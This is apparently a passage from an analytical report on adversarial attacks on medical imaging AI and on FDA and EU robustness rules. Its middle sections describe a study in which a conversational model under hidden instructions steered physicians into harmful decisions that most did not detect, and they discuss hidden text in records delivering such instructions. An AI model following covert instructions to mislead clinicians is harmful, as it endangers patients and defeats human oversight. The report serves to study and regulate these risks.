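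The generators may also have acted more like an ordinary attack. The network that judged their images had nearly the same structure as the classifier, so they could have learned patterns that only such networks detect. Zhou and colleagues asked radiologists only whether each image was real. Asking them to diagnose the altered images would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

Five breast radiologists first looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were genuine, and then at 100 more without being told that these were also genuine. Three radiologists accepted only 53% to 60% of the second set as real. The five radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them altered. For training, each studied 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference between them side by side, with no further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half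 altered.

| Experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Genuine images accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

Zhou and colleagues write that training helped the four more experienced readers to recognise altered images. Their table supports this for only one of the four, the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience correctly identified more of the altered images (up 14 percentage points) but fewer of the genuine ones (down 16 points), so she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart. The other two hardly changed on altered images, and the least experienced reader got worse. Across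 both kinds of image, the five readers were right 64% of the time both before and after training, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers suggest that clinics could tolerate some extra false alarms. Whether they could depends on how rare tampering is, as with the detector that adds noise. If someone had altered one mammogram in 1,000, even the best of the five readers would raise about 70 false alarms for each altered image they spotted.

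In practice, radiologists also have earlier mammograms and clinical notes, which the readers in this experiment did not. A tumour with no sign in those records might make them look again. But image generators have improved since 2021, and the study's images were smaller than the originals.

### Overruling a wrong answer

Radiologists can't see adversarial noise in an X-ray, but the noise doesn't hide the disease, so a radiologist who reads the image properly will see a collapsed lung that the software has missed. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect experts to catch such attacks fairly easily. They are probably right about a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer. The argument is weaker for one who sees the answer first and has many scans still to read, and it fails where nobody looks at the image.

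In October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues published a large experiment on how readily doctors reject wrong advice, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They gave 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, a series of anonymised cases from that field. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions with the help of a conversational model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

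| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering them. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

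Some physicians seem to have been harder to steer than others. The experiment had 2,485 decision points, or about 11 per physician. If half of those came under the harmful instructions and every physician had gone wrong 49% of the time, only about six of the 225 would have avoided a harmful decision altogether, but 35 did.

Barrit and colleagues left the cases unaltered and told the model to give harmful advice, so they did not test adversarial inputs. Such a model can give reasons, answer objections and keep steering the physician the same way throughout a conversation, whereas an image classifier misled by noise returns one wrong label. The 49% is therefore probably too high an estimate for image software. The experiment also compared harmful steering with helpful steering, so it doesn't show how often the physicians would have made errors on their own.

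The result applies more directly to language models that read patients' records. Text hidden in a referral letter could in principle give a model the same harmful instructions that the researchers gave openly. Some models followed a misleading word in a skin photograph, which shows that text in the input can mislead them. This experiment shows how a model could behave if it followed harmful instructions, although nobody has yet tested whether hidden text can deliver them.

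The share of attack-induced errors in image software that radiologists overrule is unknown. A manufacturer could measure it in a reader study, which compares how well clinicians do with and without the software. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes such studies as the usual main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images, so the manufacturer may have to run one anyway. It could add a small number of cases in which an attack has reversed the software's answer, without telling the readers which, and record how often they follow the wrong answer.

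Clinicians can also only catch errors in the cases they review. If clinicians reviewed 30% of cases and overruled 60% of the wrong answers they saw, they would stop 18 of every 100 changed outputs. The FDA similarly notes that when software's performance declines after it goes on sale, users may be less likely to notice if the process is highly automated, or if the output is a prognosis that different staff will follow up later.

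### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Once final, the FDA's draft guidance will describe the agency's thinking but will not be legally binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft was one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An earlier FDA agenda had placed it on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

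The FDA asks manufacturers to assess how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". They should do so "as appropriate", depending on the risk those changes carry. The agency doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable". A new scanner clearly qualifies, but it's less clear whether a computed noise pattern does, and the answer may depend on who supplies the image.

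The FDA distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. It defines repeatability as the agreement between repeated measurements of the same patient with the same operator and device, which is broader than the earlier sections' sense of submitting one file twice. Reproducibility is the agreement when the operator, the device or another condition specified in advance changes. Scanning one person twice on the same machine would test repeatability, and scanning the same specimen on several machines would test reproducibility. The FDA accepts that such studies aren't possible for some devices, for instance because repeated radiation would harm the patient or because the patient's condition is changing from minute to minute.

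The FDA suggests summarising the results with the standard deviation of a model's score for each patient, or with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Neither directly measures how often the diagnosis changes. Suppose the software reports disease when a score reaches 0.50, and repeated scans of any one patient vary around that patient's average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, a patient whose average is 0.60 will fall below the threshold in about 2% of scans, and a patient whose average is 0.52 will do so in about 34%. A manufacturer could therefore report good precision even though patients near the threshold get different answers from one scan to the next, so a regulator would also need to know how often the diagnosis changes between scans.

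The draft also notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in lighting and random noise, especially if they run on an ordinary smartphone. These are all ordinary variations, and the section on validation doesn't call for a worst-case search.

One FDA recommendation is relevant to defences that reject suspicious images. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but app A discards more images as "low quality" than app B. As an illustration, suppose each receives 1,000 images. App A discards 200 and is right about 760 of the remaining 800, or 95%. App B discards 50 and is right about 855 of the remaining 950, or 90%. App A's higher accuracy may come partly from discarding good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends repeating the analysis as if the model had got every discarded case wrong, which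 gives 76% for A and 85.5% for B. The same correction is fair for a detector of adversarial noise, because a patient whose genuine scan is rejected gets no answer.

### Attacks as a cybersecurity risk

The FDA draft covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity. The threats it lists there include poisoned training data, stolen models and "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs so that a model classifies them incorrectly. The agency suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. It also warns that adversarial training may lower accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled that trade-off.

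This is sensible advice, but the minimum tests that the FDA lists would not reveal the problem. One is fuzz testing, in which testers feed software malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, but an X-ray altered by PGD is a well-formed file. The other is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. They could try adversarial examples, but the draft doesn't tell them to, so a manufacturer could complete both tests without trying a gradient-based attack such as PGD. Checking that inputs fit expected patterns is also a weak defence against an attacker who knows about the check, as Yao and colleagues showed when they made altered images look more normal than real ones.

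For general security, the draft refers manufacturers to a separate FDA guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices. The 2023 edition's objectives include authenticity, confidentiality and timely updates. The agency reissued the guidance in February 2026, when new quality-management rules for devices took effect. Authenticity includes integrity, which means that data have not been changed without authorisation, so this objective covers a scan that an intruder alters on its way to the software. It does much less to address a clinic that alters its own photographs before submitting them, or a patch on the camera lens.

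US law places binding security obligations on manufacturers of "cyber devices", and the FDA wrote the security part of its nonbinding draft guidance to help them comply. A manufacturer therefore has a firmer legal reason to consider attackers than to measure how its software responds to a blurred image.

### Generative AI

The FDA had not set out a comprehensive approach to devices that generate text before August 2026, when it published a discussion paper. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and does not communicate even proposed expectations about the evidence manufacturers should submit. It is nevertheless the agency's most detailed discussion of what consistency might mean for a language model.

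Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises the contents. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies to obtain FDA clearance. The FDA describes ten elements that manufacturers might test before sale, depending on what the device does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The two that matter most here are:

- **Robustness, reliability and reproducibility.** Testers would repeat the same input, paraphrase it, change the order of the information and hold long conversations.
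- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that drift away from the device's purpose. A device that refuses too much would also fail.

This is much closer to the tests described for language models than anything in the 2025 draft. Another element covers dialects, accents and levels of literacy, so testing should also reveal whether a device gives worse advice to people who write informally.

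The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product, not the language model inside it, and a product can be more consistent than its model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational product with a deterministic protocol inside. A fixed protocol always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, but the language model still has to extract those facts from what the patient writes. If a rewording made the model misread a fact, the recommendation would change.

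The product can also change when another company updates the underlying model, even if the manufacturer does nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to this. Innolitics had proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a fixed set of test cases every night. This would be a useful test of consistency over time, provided the manufacturer first measured how much the answers vary from night to night when nothing has changed.

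The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this and argues that monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. It also stands to benefit, because it sells this kind of work to manufacturers, who would save money before launch. Monitoring works well for gradual changes and common errors but is poor at finding rare attacks. If someone alters one input in 1,000 and clinicians review a random 1% of 100,000 cases, they should expect to see one altered case and might not recognise it.

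According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, the FDA doesn't appear to plan a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, and its discussion paper doesn't explain how much testing each level of risk would require. The professional society RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. Drafting guidance on generative AI is another of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, but Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

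### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

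The article then sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls "adversarial examples".

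It is unclear how far these medical device provisions cover the fraud scenario. A dermatologist who photographs a patient's mole and submits the picture is an authorised user. A regulator could read the list of attacks as covering the dermatologist, because it does not repeat the words "unauthorised third parties", but the sentence before it suggests an outsider. A larger gap is that software an insurer uses only to approve payments may not be a medical device, in which case neither these provisions nor the FDA's guidance would apply to it.

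Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, most of the physicians who followed harmful advice noticed nothing suspicious, so awareness seems to be a weak safeguard.

None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires medical software to be designed to ensure repeatability and reliability but does not mention adversarial inputs.

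### No numerical pass mark

Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a numerical pass mark for robustness. Under the FDA's draft, manufacturers choose their own success criteria before the study begins and justify them clinically. They then compare the edge of a 95% confidence interval, not just the average result, with their goal. The EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify how to measure robustness. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

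Technical standards could fill in the details. The FDA recognises certain industry standards, and a manufacturer can declare that its product conforms to them. In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use mathematical proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. Certified radii belong to this family of methods. Whoever applies the standard decides what result is acceptable.

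A single limit on how much a test may alter the input may not suit every product, because a limit that suits one kind of finding could allow changes that erase another. But a manufacturer that chooses its own changes, attack and threshold can choose an easy test. A regulator could avoid both problems by fixing the method for each type of device and requiring manufacturers to publish the result, whatever it is. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering shared benchmarks for generative AI, which would let reviewers compare products.

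People who regard adversarial examples as a security threat can cite the FDA's entry on model evasion and Article 15 of the EU AI Act as official recognition. They would object that the FDA's minimum tests omit the attack, and that both authorities pay more attention to intruders than to users who profit from a wrong answer.

The FDA's guidance is less useful to those who regard adversarial examples as evidence of an unreliable model. The FDA also warns that a model can learn features peculiar to its training data that have nothing to do with the disease, but it recommends checking for this with varied test data and separate results for each group of patients and type of equipment. It treats adversarial examples as something attackers make, and does not suggest using them to find fragile features in software that nobody would attack. A manufacturer could still offer such a test as evidence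 of robustness, since the guidance allows alternative approaches.

The FDA's validation advice most supports advocates of testing ordinary variation, since it covers foreseeable changes, repeated measurements and different equipment. But the agency asks for precision studies only when feasible and appropriate, so a manufacturer might market a product without imaging any patient twice.
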